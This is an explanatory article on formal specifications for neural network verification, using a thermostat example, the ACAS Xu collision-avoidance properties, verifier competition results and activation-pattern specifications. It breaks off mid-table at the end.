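# Formal specifications of neural networks: properties of one network's internals and properties meant to hold across many networks

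## What it means to specify a neural network formally

A formal specification of a neural network is a mathematically precise statement of what the network must do, written so that a computer program can check it. The idea comes from formal methods, a branch of computer science in which engineers describe a system and its requirements mathematically, then prove that the system meets the requirements. Researchers have written specifications for networks that recognise images, choose the picture quality of a video stream, and advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Some specifications concern only a network's inputs and outputs, while others refer to values inside one particular trained network.

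### Neurons, layers and training

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. In much verification work that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A ReLU neuron is "on" if its activation is above zero and "off" otherwise. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In a classifier, the output is a list of scores, one for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is the answer.

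Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, describes a network small enough to understand from its weights. Its three hidden neurons compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2), and its output is the first plus the second minus the third. The last two terms together always equal x2, so the output is max(x1 − x2, 0) + x2, which is the larger of the two inputs. Bollig then keeps the same layout but changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and −0.1. The inputs (3, 2) then give 3.049, (4, 9) gives 9.026, and (4, 93) gives 92.79. These outputs are close to the larger input but not equal to it, and it is no longer obvious from the weights what function the network computes.

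Trained networks look like the second version. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs agree well with a set of examples. Nobody picks the individual weights, so an engineer can't point to a line of the program and say what it is for.

### Why a trained network usually has no specification

According to Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, people usually use machine learning because they have examples of inputs with their outputs but no general algorithm for computing the outputs. Lacking that algorithm often means lacking a specification too. A complete specification of an animal classifier would have to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could write that definition would probably not need the network. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification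 for Deep Neural Networks*, call a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" for tasks that imitate human perception. Conventional safety-critical software commonly has a requirements document, but networks often have only their examples, as Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) point out in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*.

Correct behavior can be hard to specify outside perception too. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, consider a network that picks the bitrate for the next few seconds of a video. Its inputs are a few simple measurements, such as how much video the player has already stored, but for most combinations of them it is hard to call any one bitrate incorrect.

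People can usually write only a partial specification. The engineers behind ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, formulated nine properties for its networks. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, one is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This rules out one dangerous answer but does not specify which way to turn. For image classifiers, the usual partial specification is local robustness, which requires every input within a small distance of a given example to get the same label as the example. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) attributes the popularity of local robustness to its being well defined even where describing the whole task is impractical. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) instead extracts specifications from the on/off patterns of the trained network's neurons.

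### Preconditions, postconditions and verifiers

Most of these statements share one form. Write f for the function that the network computes. Then the specification is

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

The precondition P selects the inputs that the rule covers, and the postcondition Q states what the output must satisfy for those inputs. Seshia and colleagues let Q refer to the input as well, which some properties require, such as "the output equals the larger of the two inputs." The rule places no requirement on the output when the input doesn't satisfy P. If no input satisfies P, every network satisfies the rule, so the rule is useless.

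A proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition P, usually infinitely many, whereas a test checks only one. A program called a verifier attempts the proof by searching for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output breaks the postcondition (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). If the verifier establishes that none exists, it has proved the property. Marabou, a widely used verifier, can return a guarantee, a counterexample or an inconclusive result (*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, 2025). An inconclusive result, which can occur for instance when the verifier runs out of time, is not evidence against the network.

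Verifiers time out because a network's neurons can be on or off in too many combinations. Bollig translates each ReLU neuron into an either-or statement: either the weighted sum z is at most zero and the activation is zero, or z is above zero and the activation equals z. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, only linear arithmetic remains, which computers handle easily. Two neurons allow at most four combinations, but the ACAS Xu network that Gopinath and colleagues studied has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which allow up to 2^300, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers rule out most combinations without checking each one, and *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) reports that modern verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters. But the problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, as *Floating-Point Neural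 Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Verification and validation

Verification means proving that a network satisfies a specification. It doesn't show whether the specification was a good one, which engineers check through validation. *Product Validation*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, says that verification shows "the product was done right" and validation shows "the right product was done".

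A landlord orders an air conditioner that must start whenever the room is at least one degree warmer than the dial setting. A technician verifies that it does by warming the room and watching a thermometer. The tenant then finds that the machine runs all night with the windows open. It still meets the landlord's requirement, which didn't mention windows. Only someone who knew how people use the room could have noticed this omission.

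Validating a neural network's specification means checking that the formula expresses what its author intended and that the intention was right. A verifier can do neither, because it will prove a mistaken formula as readily as a correct one. This is why Seshia and colleagues stress that verification is most meaningful when the specification is high-quality.

### Which words a formula may use

A property is network-independent if its formula uses only inputs, outputs or agreed human concepts. A concept such as "wheels" needs a further function that measures how strongly it is present in an input. A property is network-specific if its formula refers to the neurons or internal values of one trained network. The classification depends on the terms in the formula, not on whether the formula is true. A network-independent property can be stated for any network with the same task and interface,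 though some of those networks may well fail it.

VNN-LIB, the standard language for giving properties to verifiers, illustrates the distinction. In version 1.0 the only variables were the network's inputs and outputs, so users could not write properties of hidden neurons. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that also allows variables for hidden values. A query in the new language declares how many inputs and outputs a network must have and their shapes. It does not name a particular model, and its variable names need not match anything in the model file. Roy and colleagues chose this design so that nobody has to rewrite a query after reorganising or re-exporting a network. To mention a hidden value, however, a user must add a "declare-hidden" line that gives the value's name in the model file, which makes the formula depend on how that file is organised.

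A specification can be reused unchanged only for networks with the same interface, which means that their inputs match in number, order and meaning. For example, a rule about two temperatures in degrees Celsius must be rewritten before it applies to a replacement network that takes only their difference as input.

### A network with two hidden neurons

The air conditioner can serve once more. Let x1 be the temperature of the room and x2 the setting on the dial, and let a small network decide when to cool. All its biases are zero, and it computes

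h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 − h2

The machine starts when y is above zero. With the room at 25 degrees and the dial at 22, h1 is 3, h2 is 0 and y is 3. With the room at 20 and the dial still at 22, h1 is 0, h2 is 2 and y is −2. The output y always equals x1 − x2, because h1 equals this difference when it is positive and h2 equals its size when it is negative.

Here are two properties of this network.

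- The temperature rule: if x1 ≥ x2 + 1, then y > 0.
- The neuron rule: if h1 is on and h2 is off, then y > 0.

To prove the temperature rule, suppose x1 ≥ x2 + 1. Then h1 = x1 − x2 ≥ 1. Also, x2 − x1 ≤ −1, so ReLU gives h2 = 0. Hence y = h1 − 0 ≥ 1 > 0.

A verifier would reach the same result by searching for a counterexample, an input with x1 ≥ x2 + 1 and y ≤ 0. Of the four on/off combinations, the precondition allows only "h1 on, h2 off". In that case y = x1 − x2 ≥ 1, which contradicts y ≤ 0, so no counterexample exists.

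The neuron rule takes one line. If h1 is on, h1 > 0; if h2 is off, h2 = 0; so y = h1 − h2 = h1 > 0. This proof never uses the first layer. It would go through whatever h1 and h2 responded to, as long as the output remained h1 − h2. (The rule is also longer than it needs to be. Whenever h1 is on, x1 exceeds x2 and h2 must be off, so "h1 on" would do by itself. Gopinath and colleagues look for patterns from which one can drop nothing more.)

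Now exchange the two hidden neurons, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. The new network computes

h1 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h2 − h1

and y is still x1 − x2 for every input.

| Room x1 | Dial x2 | Original h1, h2 | Swapped h1, h2 | y in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| 22.5 | 22 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 22 | 22 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
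| 20 | 22 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | −2 |

The temperature rule still holds without a new proof, because its formula contains only x1, x2 and y, and the relation between them is the same as before. The neuron rule is now false. For example, with the room at 20 and the dial at 22, h1 is on, h2 is off, and y is −2. In the swapped network, h1 is on and h2 is off exactly when the room is colder than the setting, so y is below zero in every case the rule covers.

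The tools would not detect the swap. Under Roy and colleagues' rules, a query about hidden values fits a model file if the file contains a value with the right name, type and shape. The swapped network can meet that condition, so a verifier would accept the old query and return a counterexample such as (20, 22). The engineer would then suspect a fault in the new network, even though it behaves exactly like the old one.

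Someone who knows about the swap can repair the rule by exchanging h1 and h2 in it. Every hidden layer with more than one neuron permits such reorderings, and retraining usually changes the weights as well, so a repair will not always be this easy. Looking inside the network helped to find the rule, but it is better to state the rule in terms of the inputs and output. In the original network, "h1 on and h2 off" means the same as x1 > x2, so the neuron rule becomes "if x1 > x2, then y > 0". That statement is network-independent and true of both networks. It is also stronger than the temperature rule, since it covers a room at 22.5 degrees with the dial at 22.

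The example raises two questions. The first is which statements stay true when the network changes. Here, a change that altered no output made a proved rule false. The second is who can judge whether a statement is right. A technician or a tenant can read the temperature rule and object that one degree is too much, or that the rule ignores the windows. Neither can judge "h1 on and h2 off" until somebody works out what h1 and h2 respond to, which took a line of algebra for two neurons and may be far harder for 300.

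## Properties written over inputs and outputs

Most verification work uses rules of the same form as the temperature rule for the air conditioner, with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the output. An engineer can check such a rule against the old network, its replacement, or a hand-written program that does the same job.

In 2018 Seshia and colleagues surveyed the properties that researchers had specified for neural networks. Many have this form or a similar one. For example, a loan network should not reject an applicant while approving a poorer but otherwise identical one, and a car detector should give the same answer when the car appears slightly further to the left. Other properties in the survey don't concern the function f, such as the assumption that future inputs will resemble the training data, or the correctness of the training program.

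Some properties concern the whole system that contains the network. For a car with automatic emergency braking, the rule might be that whenever the car is moving, its distance to every obstacle exceeds a safe minimum. This rule still applies if the network or the camera is replaced, because it mentions neither. However, it doesn't specify what the network should output for a given picture. Seshia and colleagues derived constraints on a network's inputs from rules like this one, but they describe those constraints as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network.

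### Robustness around one example

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, observe that verification work deals almost exclusively with small regions around known inputs. Local robustness is the standard case. For a fixed example a and a distance δ:

for every x, if ‖x − a‖∞ ≤ δ, then label(f(x)) = label(f(a)).

The double bars with the ∞ sign stand for the largest difference in any single input. With δ = 0.05, every input may move at the same time, each by up to 0.05 in either direction.

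In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested this property on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using five arbitrary inputs and five values of δ between 0.01 and 0.1. Around the first input, their verifier found counterexamples at 0.05 and proved robustness at 0.025, so the largest safe distance lies between these two values. Around the fifth input, the network was robust even at 0.1, but that proof took about four hours, compared with six seconds at 0.01. A larger region usually gives the verifier more on/off combinations to rule out.

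Since a is fixed, a single run of the network on x shows whether x breaks the property. But the proof covers only the neighbourhood of a, and such neighbourhoods tend not to contain unseen test images, as the section on activation patterns describes.

### Properties that compare two runs

Global properties are not defined around a fixed example. The following three are each meant to hold for every pair x and x′ in the network's input range.

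- Monotonicity: if x′ is at least as large as x in input i and equal to x in every other input, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).
- Lipschitz continuity with constant K: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖∞.
- Global robustness: if ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ ε.

The air conditioner, whose output y is the room temperature minus the dial setting, has all three properties. Raising the room temperature never lowers y. If the room temperature and the dial setting each change by at most some amount, y changes by at most twice that amount, so K is 2. The third formula therefore holds with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. In general, a Lipschitz constant K gives global robustness with ε = Kδ.

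A counterexample to any of these properties has to be a pair of inputs, because no single run can violate them. For example, if the network gives y = 3 for a room at 25 degrees and a dial at 22, we can't tell from that alone whether y rises with the room temperature. Computer scientists call a property that relates several runs of the same system a hyperproperty.

The formula for global robustness limits how much the scores can change, whereas local robustness required equal labels. Boetius and Leue explain why requiring equal labels fails globally. If any two inputs within 0.1 of each other had to get the same decision, the air conditioner would have to make the same decision at 20.0 and 20.1 degrees, at 20.1 and 20.2, and so on up to 25, so it could never switch on. Every useful classifier has a decision boundary with close pairs of inputs on either side of it. One remedy is to limit the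 change in the scores, as above. Another is to add an output meaning "not robust here" and require equal labels only for close pairs where neither input receives that output.

An ordinary verifier can still check a hyperproperty if it is given a larger network that contains copies of the original network f. Boetius and Leue begin the larger network with a small, hand-constructed one that maps a simple box of numbers to exactly the pairs of inputs that the property compares. Two copies of f then process one input each. A final hand-constructed network takes both inputs and both outputs and computes a number that is zero or more exactly when the pair satisfies the postcondition. For global robustness, that number is ε minus the largest change in any score. The verifier then checks whether any single run of the larger network can produce a number below zero, and Boetius and Leue prove that the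 answer determines whether the hyperproperty holds.

The construction doubles the number of neurons, and the search covers the whole input range instead of a small neighbourhood. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks. Checking fairness can require more than two copies of the network. Under one fairness rule, changing a sensitive attribute must not change the decision, and for an attribute with ten possible values the larger network contains ten copies of f. Boetius and Leue think this rule is too simple, because a network satisfies it trivially if its developers leave the attribute out of its inputs, and doing so is known not to make decisions fair in practice.

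Formulas like these are short but easy to get wrong. In their monotonicity example, Boetius and Leue want output j not to increase when input i increases, but their formula constrains only input i and lets all the other inputs differ. If two input vectors agree on input i and differ elsewhere, the precondition holds in either order, so output j must be the same for both. A network can therefore satisfy the formula only if output j depends on input i alone. The matching rule for the air conditioner would compare a room at 20 degrees and a dial at 15 with a room at 25 and a dial at 30. The second room is warmer, but y drops from 5 to −5, so a working thermostat would violate the rule. Seshia and colleagues include the missing condition, "all else being equal", in their loan example.

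### Ten properties for 45 networks

Engineers have written input-output rules by hand for video streaming and congestion control, but the most studied set is the one for ACAS Xu. The system takes seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It outputs one of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

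The original design was a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers replaced the table with neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. To make each lookup faster, they trained 45 separate networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine times until loss of vertical separation (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds). Each network takes the remaining five quantities as inputs and scores each advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

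Katz and colleagues defined ten properties, where Cordeiro and colleagues count nine, and stated for each one which networks it was for.

| | Requirement | Intended networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1500 | all 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
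| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 | all proved |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: the same | 42 | all proved |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout |
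| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |

The definitions express these descriptions as numerical bounds. For properties 1 and 2, "distant and much slower" means that the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 or more. For property 3, the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. Its heading relative to the aircraft is at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

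Anyone who knows about flying can examine numbers like these. At the speeds in property 3, the two aircraft cover the distance between them in less than a second, during which a strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees. The property therefore applies only to the last moment of an encounter, not to the minute before it. It also covers intruders whose course deviates slightly to one side of head-on but not their mirror images. Angles run from −π to π, so a heading just past exactly opposite is close to −π, and the formula excludes it.

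Property 7 shows why the choice of network matters. Its description in words forbids strong turns "if vertical separation is large", but its formula lets the five inputs take any values in their ranges, and no input measures vertical separation. The condition comes only from the instruction to test the property on one network, the one for 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation and a previous advisory of "clear of conflict". The same formula can be applied to any of the 45 networks, since they all have the same five inputs and five outputs, but on the network for zero seconds it would forbid a strong turn just when the aircraft may need one. If the developers had kept a single network with seven inputs, the precondition would include the condition on vertical separation.

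Later work tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks anyway, as does VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs verifiers on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 186 instances in the ACAS Xu benchmark, of which 139 held and 47 failed. It numbers the instances but doesn't give the property and network for each. If the instances are numbered by property, and by network within each property, then properties 3 and 4 each fail on exactly three networks. These are the three that Katz and colleagues left out, where the previous advisory is "clear of conflict" and loss of vertical separation is 60, 80 or 100 seconds away. With that much time, "clear of conflict" may well be the right advisory, so these failures probably aren't errors by the networks.

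On the same reading, property 2 fails on 34 of its 36 intended networks, one fewer than Katz and colleagues found in 2017. They used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, and warned that their safeguards did not guarantee correct results, so a rounding error may explain the difference.

Whichever count is right, property 2 failed on almost every network tested, and Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable. The specification was wrong because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8, however, exposed an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. In both cases the verifier's output was a list of five numbers, and only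 people who knew how the system should behave could tell whether the specification or the network needed correcting.

### Languages in which the network is a parameter

Specification languages make it easy to check one formula against many networks. In DNNP, a language embedded in Python, the line `N = Network("N")` declares a network without specifying which one. The user supplies a model file when running the check, as DNNV's *Introduction to DNNP* explains, and can also wait until then to set numbers such as the robustness distance. The property has the usual form `Forall(x, Implies(P, Q))`, where Q may contain `N(x)`. DNNP supports only one input variable per property, so a user can't write monotonicity as a statement about x and x′.

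A VNN-LIB query describes the counterexample instead of the rule. Apart from a line with the version number, the temperature rule looks like this in version 2.0:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float64 [2])
  (declare-output Y float64 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] (+ X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

The first assertion is the precondition and the second is the opposite of the postcondition. If no input satisfies both, the rule holds.

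Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so comparing two runs required merging two copies of the network into a single model file. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then checks a different file from the one in use, and that it cannot reuse results about one copy when analysing the other. In version 2.0, a query can declare several networks and state that one is equal to another, so it can express the properties on the previous pages directly.

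Benchmark designers had also built parts of specifications into the models because VNN-LIB could not express them. One competition benchmark concerns a network that predicts how to run a power grid. The grid's rules involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB did not support, so the designers built the calculation of rule violations into the network and left a simple bound on the result as the formula. Anyone who replaces the network has to attach that calculation again, and the formula alone shows very little of the requirement.

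### What an input-output formula takes for granted

People state requirements in units such as feet, degrees and seconds, but networks usually receive rescaled numbers, because training works better when all inputs have a similar magnitude. Verification researchers call this mismatch the embedding gap.

Suppose that the developers of a network rescale each speed by subtracting the middle of its range and dividing by the width. In the ACAS Xu properties the aircraft's own speed runs from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, so the middle is 650 and the width 1,100. The condition "at least 1,145 feet per second" becomes

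(1145 − 650) / 1100 = 0.45,

and the verifier needs the condition "at least 0.45". The intruder's speed runs from 0 to 1,200, so "at most 60" becomes "at most −0.45". (The odd figure of 55,947.691 feet also looks like a round number on some other scale that somebody converted back.)

If an engineer forgets the conversion and writes 1145 into the query, no real flight satisfies the precondition, because the rescaled speed never exceeds 0.5. If the query includes the usual range limits, the verifier reports that the property holds for any network. Without those limits, it checks the network's output for an aircraft flying at 1,260,150 feet per second, or 384 kilometres per second. Smaller mistakes are harder to notice. If a replacement network takes speeds in metres per second and the limit for the intruder stays at 60, the query still describes a possible flight and the verifier's answer looks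 plausible, but it covers intruders up to three times as fast as intended.

The change that a distance δ allows in a robustness property also depends on the scale. On unscaled speeds, δ = 0.05 allows a change of 0.05 feet per second. After the rescaling above, it allows 55 feet per second for the aircraft's own speed and 60 for the intruder's. For an angle that ranges over a full circle, it allows 18 degrees. Two networks that scale their inputs differently can therefore both be "robust at 0.05" but have very different guarantees.

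Outputs raise the same problem. In ACAS Xu the lowest score marks the best advisory, while in most classifiers the highest score marks the best class. If a replacement network used the usual convention, a property that meant "not the best advisory" would mean "not the worst". Nine of the ten properties only compare scores with one another, so they keep their meaning if a new network multiplies all its scores by ten. Property 1 would change meaning because it compares a score with a fixed threshold of 1500. Angles also need an agreed direction. Katz and colleagues measure them counter-clockwise, which is why "from the left" in property 5 means a positive angle. For a network trained on clockwise angles, the same property would require a right turn when the intruder is on the right.

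DNNP helps somewhat because a specification can import the Python code that prepares the network's inputs. An engineer can write a limit as 1145 and let the code convert it to 0.45. But imported code generally works only on concrete numbers, not on the variable x that stands for all inputs, so engineers can use it to convert the limits in a formula but not to include a complicated preparation step in the proof.

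The gap is much wider for images, because no simple conversion turns "a car twenty metres ahead" into pixels. Seshia and colleagues propose stating properties over a description s of the scene and adding a function R that renders the scene as a picture. Robustness then means that if two scenes s and s′ are similar, f(R(s)) and f(R(s′)) are similar. One competition benchmark takes a similar approach, with a trained image generator as R. The generator receives a distance and four other numbers and draws a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the property requires the two distances to agree. The best verifiers proved 8 of the 21 instances and found counterexamples to 12. The proofs hold only for pictures the generator can draw, which may not include everything a camera would see, and a counterexample may result from an error in the generator.

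A network's interface also includes its arithmetic. Verifiers often treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds. The VNN-COMP organisers check each counterexample by running the network on it in one fixed software environment, and they note that an input very close to a property's boundary can satisfy the property in one environment and violate it in another. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB lets the user declare the number format, as `float64` does in the example above.

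### How far verifiers get

The regular part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, nearly all of them input-output properties of a single run. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers produced in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. α,β-CROWN starts from the permitted range of each input and computes lower and upper bounds for the neurons, layer by layer. If a neuron's bounds lie on one side of zero, it is certainly on or certainly off, and the verifier doesn't have to consider both cases. If the bounds on the output don't settle the property, the verifier divides the problem, for instance by treating "on" and "off" separately for one undecided neuron, and computes tighter bounds for each part. Katz and colleagues had already found that after they split about a tenth of the neurons in an ACAS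 Xu network, such bounds often decided all the rest.

ACAS Xu is no longer hard to verify. Three verifiers solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. In 2017, the 41 successful proofs of property 1 took four and a half days in total. If the instances are in the order assumed above, the verifier PyRAT proved property 1 for all 45 networks in under three seconds each, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to property 7 in 0.37 seconds, where Katz and colleagues had run out of time. The computers differ, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

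Other benchmarks are harder, as the winner's results show.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13 thousand | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety of controllers over their whole state space | 1–4 thousand | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 33 thousand–37 million | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4 thousand | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
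| Image classifiers trained to be robust | not listed | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers | 68–76 thousand | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The winner handled the largest network in the table easily, partly because some of that network's properties let only a few pixels change. Yet it failed in more than a third of the cases on transformers two thousand times smaller. The controller results are encouraging for global properties because those proofs cover every state the controller can be in, though each state consists of only two to six numbers.

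Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter takes a network and a property and rewrites the network in a way that leaves more neurons undecided, without changing the function it computes or whether the property holds. On a benchmark that mixes rewritten networks with their originals, the two leading verifiers solved all 120 instances, while PyRAT solved 94 and another competitor, NNV, solved 57. If an engineer replaces a network with an equivalent one, a verifier that proved a property of the original may therefore run out of time on the replacement.

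Verifiers also make mistakes, and the competition deducts fifteen times as many points for an incorrect result as it awards for a correct one. The winner had one incorrect result, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Some benchmarks are poor at revealing such errors. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, far more than any other verifier. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore miss a verifier that wrongly reports proofs.

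Properties that compare runs are new to the competition in their direct form. The 2026 round had two such sets built on ACAS Xu, both available only in VNN-LIB 2.0. In the set named for monotonicity, four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50 instances. In the set named for isomorphic networks (networks alike in structure), α,β-CROWN proved 46 instances and refuted 4. Ladner and colleagues do not describe either set. The monotonicity results could mean that the networks respond erratically, or that they should not be expected to be monotone. If an aircraft turns left for an intruder on one side and right for an intruder on the other, the network's scores may properly rise and then fall as the angle to the intruder grows.

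## Activation patterns used as specifications

The usual specification for an image classifier is local robustness around example pictures. In 2023 Chuqin Geng, Nham Le and four colleagues proposed another kind in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. They look for neurons in the trained network that are consistently on or consistently off for nearly every example of a class. A verifier then tries to prove that any input producing those neuron states gets that class's label.

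### The objection to "data as specification"

The team calls the usual approach "data as specification" because it covers only the examples and the inputs immediately around them. Their main experiments use MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Each picture has 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1.

For one test picture of a 1, the closest training picture of a 1 is 0.5294 away, measured as before by the largest difference in any single pixel. But the network classifies an altered version of that training picture, only 0.2 away from it, as an 8. A proof of robustness around the training picture must therefore stop short of 0.2, so it cannot cover the test picture. The same problem affects all ten digits. The smallest distance between any two pictures of the same digit is well above 0.05, the largest distance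 that the 2021 verification competition used.

Part of this gap comes from how distance is measured. If a single pixel has ink in one picture and none in the other, the distance is already 1, however alike the pictures look. Handwritten digits rarely line up pixel for pixel, so even two neat 1s can be far apart. But the team also measured straight-line distance, and the pictures were still much further apart than the distances verifiers can handle.

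### How to obtain a pattern

A neural activation pattern, or NAP, is a pair (A, D) of disjoint sets of neurons. An input follows the pattern if it turns on every neuron in A and turns off every neuron in D. The other neurons can be on or off. In the air conditioner example, "h1 on and h2 off" is the pattern with A = {h1} and D = {h2}. If both sets are empty, every input follows the pattern, and adding neurons to either set can only reduce the set of inputs that do. The neurons may come from any hidden layer, whereas Gopinath and colleagues use a decision tree to learn their rules from one layer at a time.

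To mine a pattern for a label, the team uses the training examples with that label and a threshold δ above 0.5. (Here δ is a share of examples, and ε is the distance in a robustness property.)

1. Run every example through the network and count, for each neuron, how many examples turn it on.
2. Put the neuron in A if that share is at least δ.
3. Put it in D if the share is at most 1 − δ.
4. Leave it free otherwise.

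The paper illustrates this with a network of six neurons that separates ten green points from ten red ones.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green points that turn it on | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Green pattern at δ = 1 | on | free | off | on | off | on |
| Red points that turn it on | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Red pattern at δ = 1 | free | on | off | off | on | free |

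(The paper prints neurons 4 and 5 of the red pattern the wrong way round.) At δ = 0.8, both patterns require every neuron to be either on or off. The green pattern now also requires neuron 2 to be off, and the red pattern now also requires neuron 1 to be on and neuron 6 to be off. Only eight green points and seven red points follow these patterns. Lowering δ therefore makes a pattern stricter, although the paper calls it relaxing.

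Seven red points out of ten is also less than the 80 per cent that δ = 0.8 might suggest, because the threshold limits the exceptions for each neuron separately, and different points can be exceptions for different neurons. The paper's formal definition is stricter and requires at least a share δ of the class to follow the whole pattern. The paper describes its mining algorithm as an approximation to this. The exceptions add up across hundreds of neurons, as the MNIST results show.

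| δ | Test 1s that follow the pattern for 1 (of 1,135) | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern (of 10,000) | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 778 | 0 |

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* reports that at δ = 0.99, 83 to 91 per cent of the neurons in each digit's pattern also occur in at least one other digit's pattern.

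### Three properties to prove

Write P_i for the pattern of class i. The team proposes three properties.

- Non-ambiguity: for every input x and any two different classes i and j, if x follows P_i, then x does not follow P_j.
- NAP robustness: for every input x that follows P_i, the network's score for class i is higher than its score for any other class.
- NAP-augmented robustness: the same, but only for inputs that also lie within a distance ε of a given example that the network assigns to class i.

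Non-ambiguity holds automatically if some neuron must be on in one pattern and off in the other, as with neurons 4 and 5 in the coloured-points example. The paper's text says the property fails in this case, but its results count such pairs as trivially proved. For the remaining pairs, a verifier has to show that no input follows both patterns.

NAP robustness is the strongest of the three claims about labels. If it holds, NAP-augmented robustness holds around every example and for every ε. Any counterexample to NAP-augmented robustness also refutes NAP robustness, because the counterexample follows the pattern.

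A pattern also makes verification easier, because it fixes many neurons as on or off before the search begins. On an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, the pattern for the digit 0 at δ = 0.99 fixes 751 of the 1,024 neurons. That leaves at most 2^273 on/off combinations instead of 2^1,024.

### Results on digits and small photographs

The team's main result concerns the digit 1. They began with the training image described above, which has a misclassified version 0.2 away, and gave the verifier Marabou ten minutes to rule out each of the nine wrong labels.

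| Inputs considered | Wrong labels ruled out | Counterexample found | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
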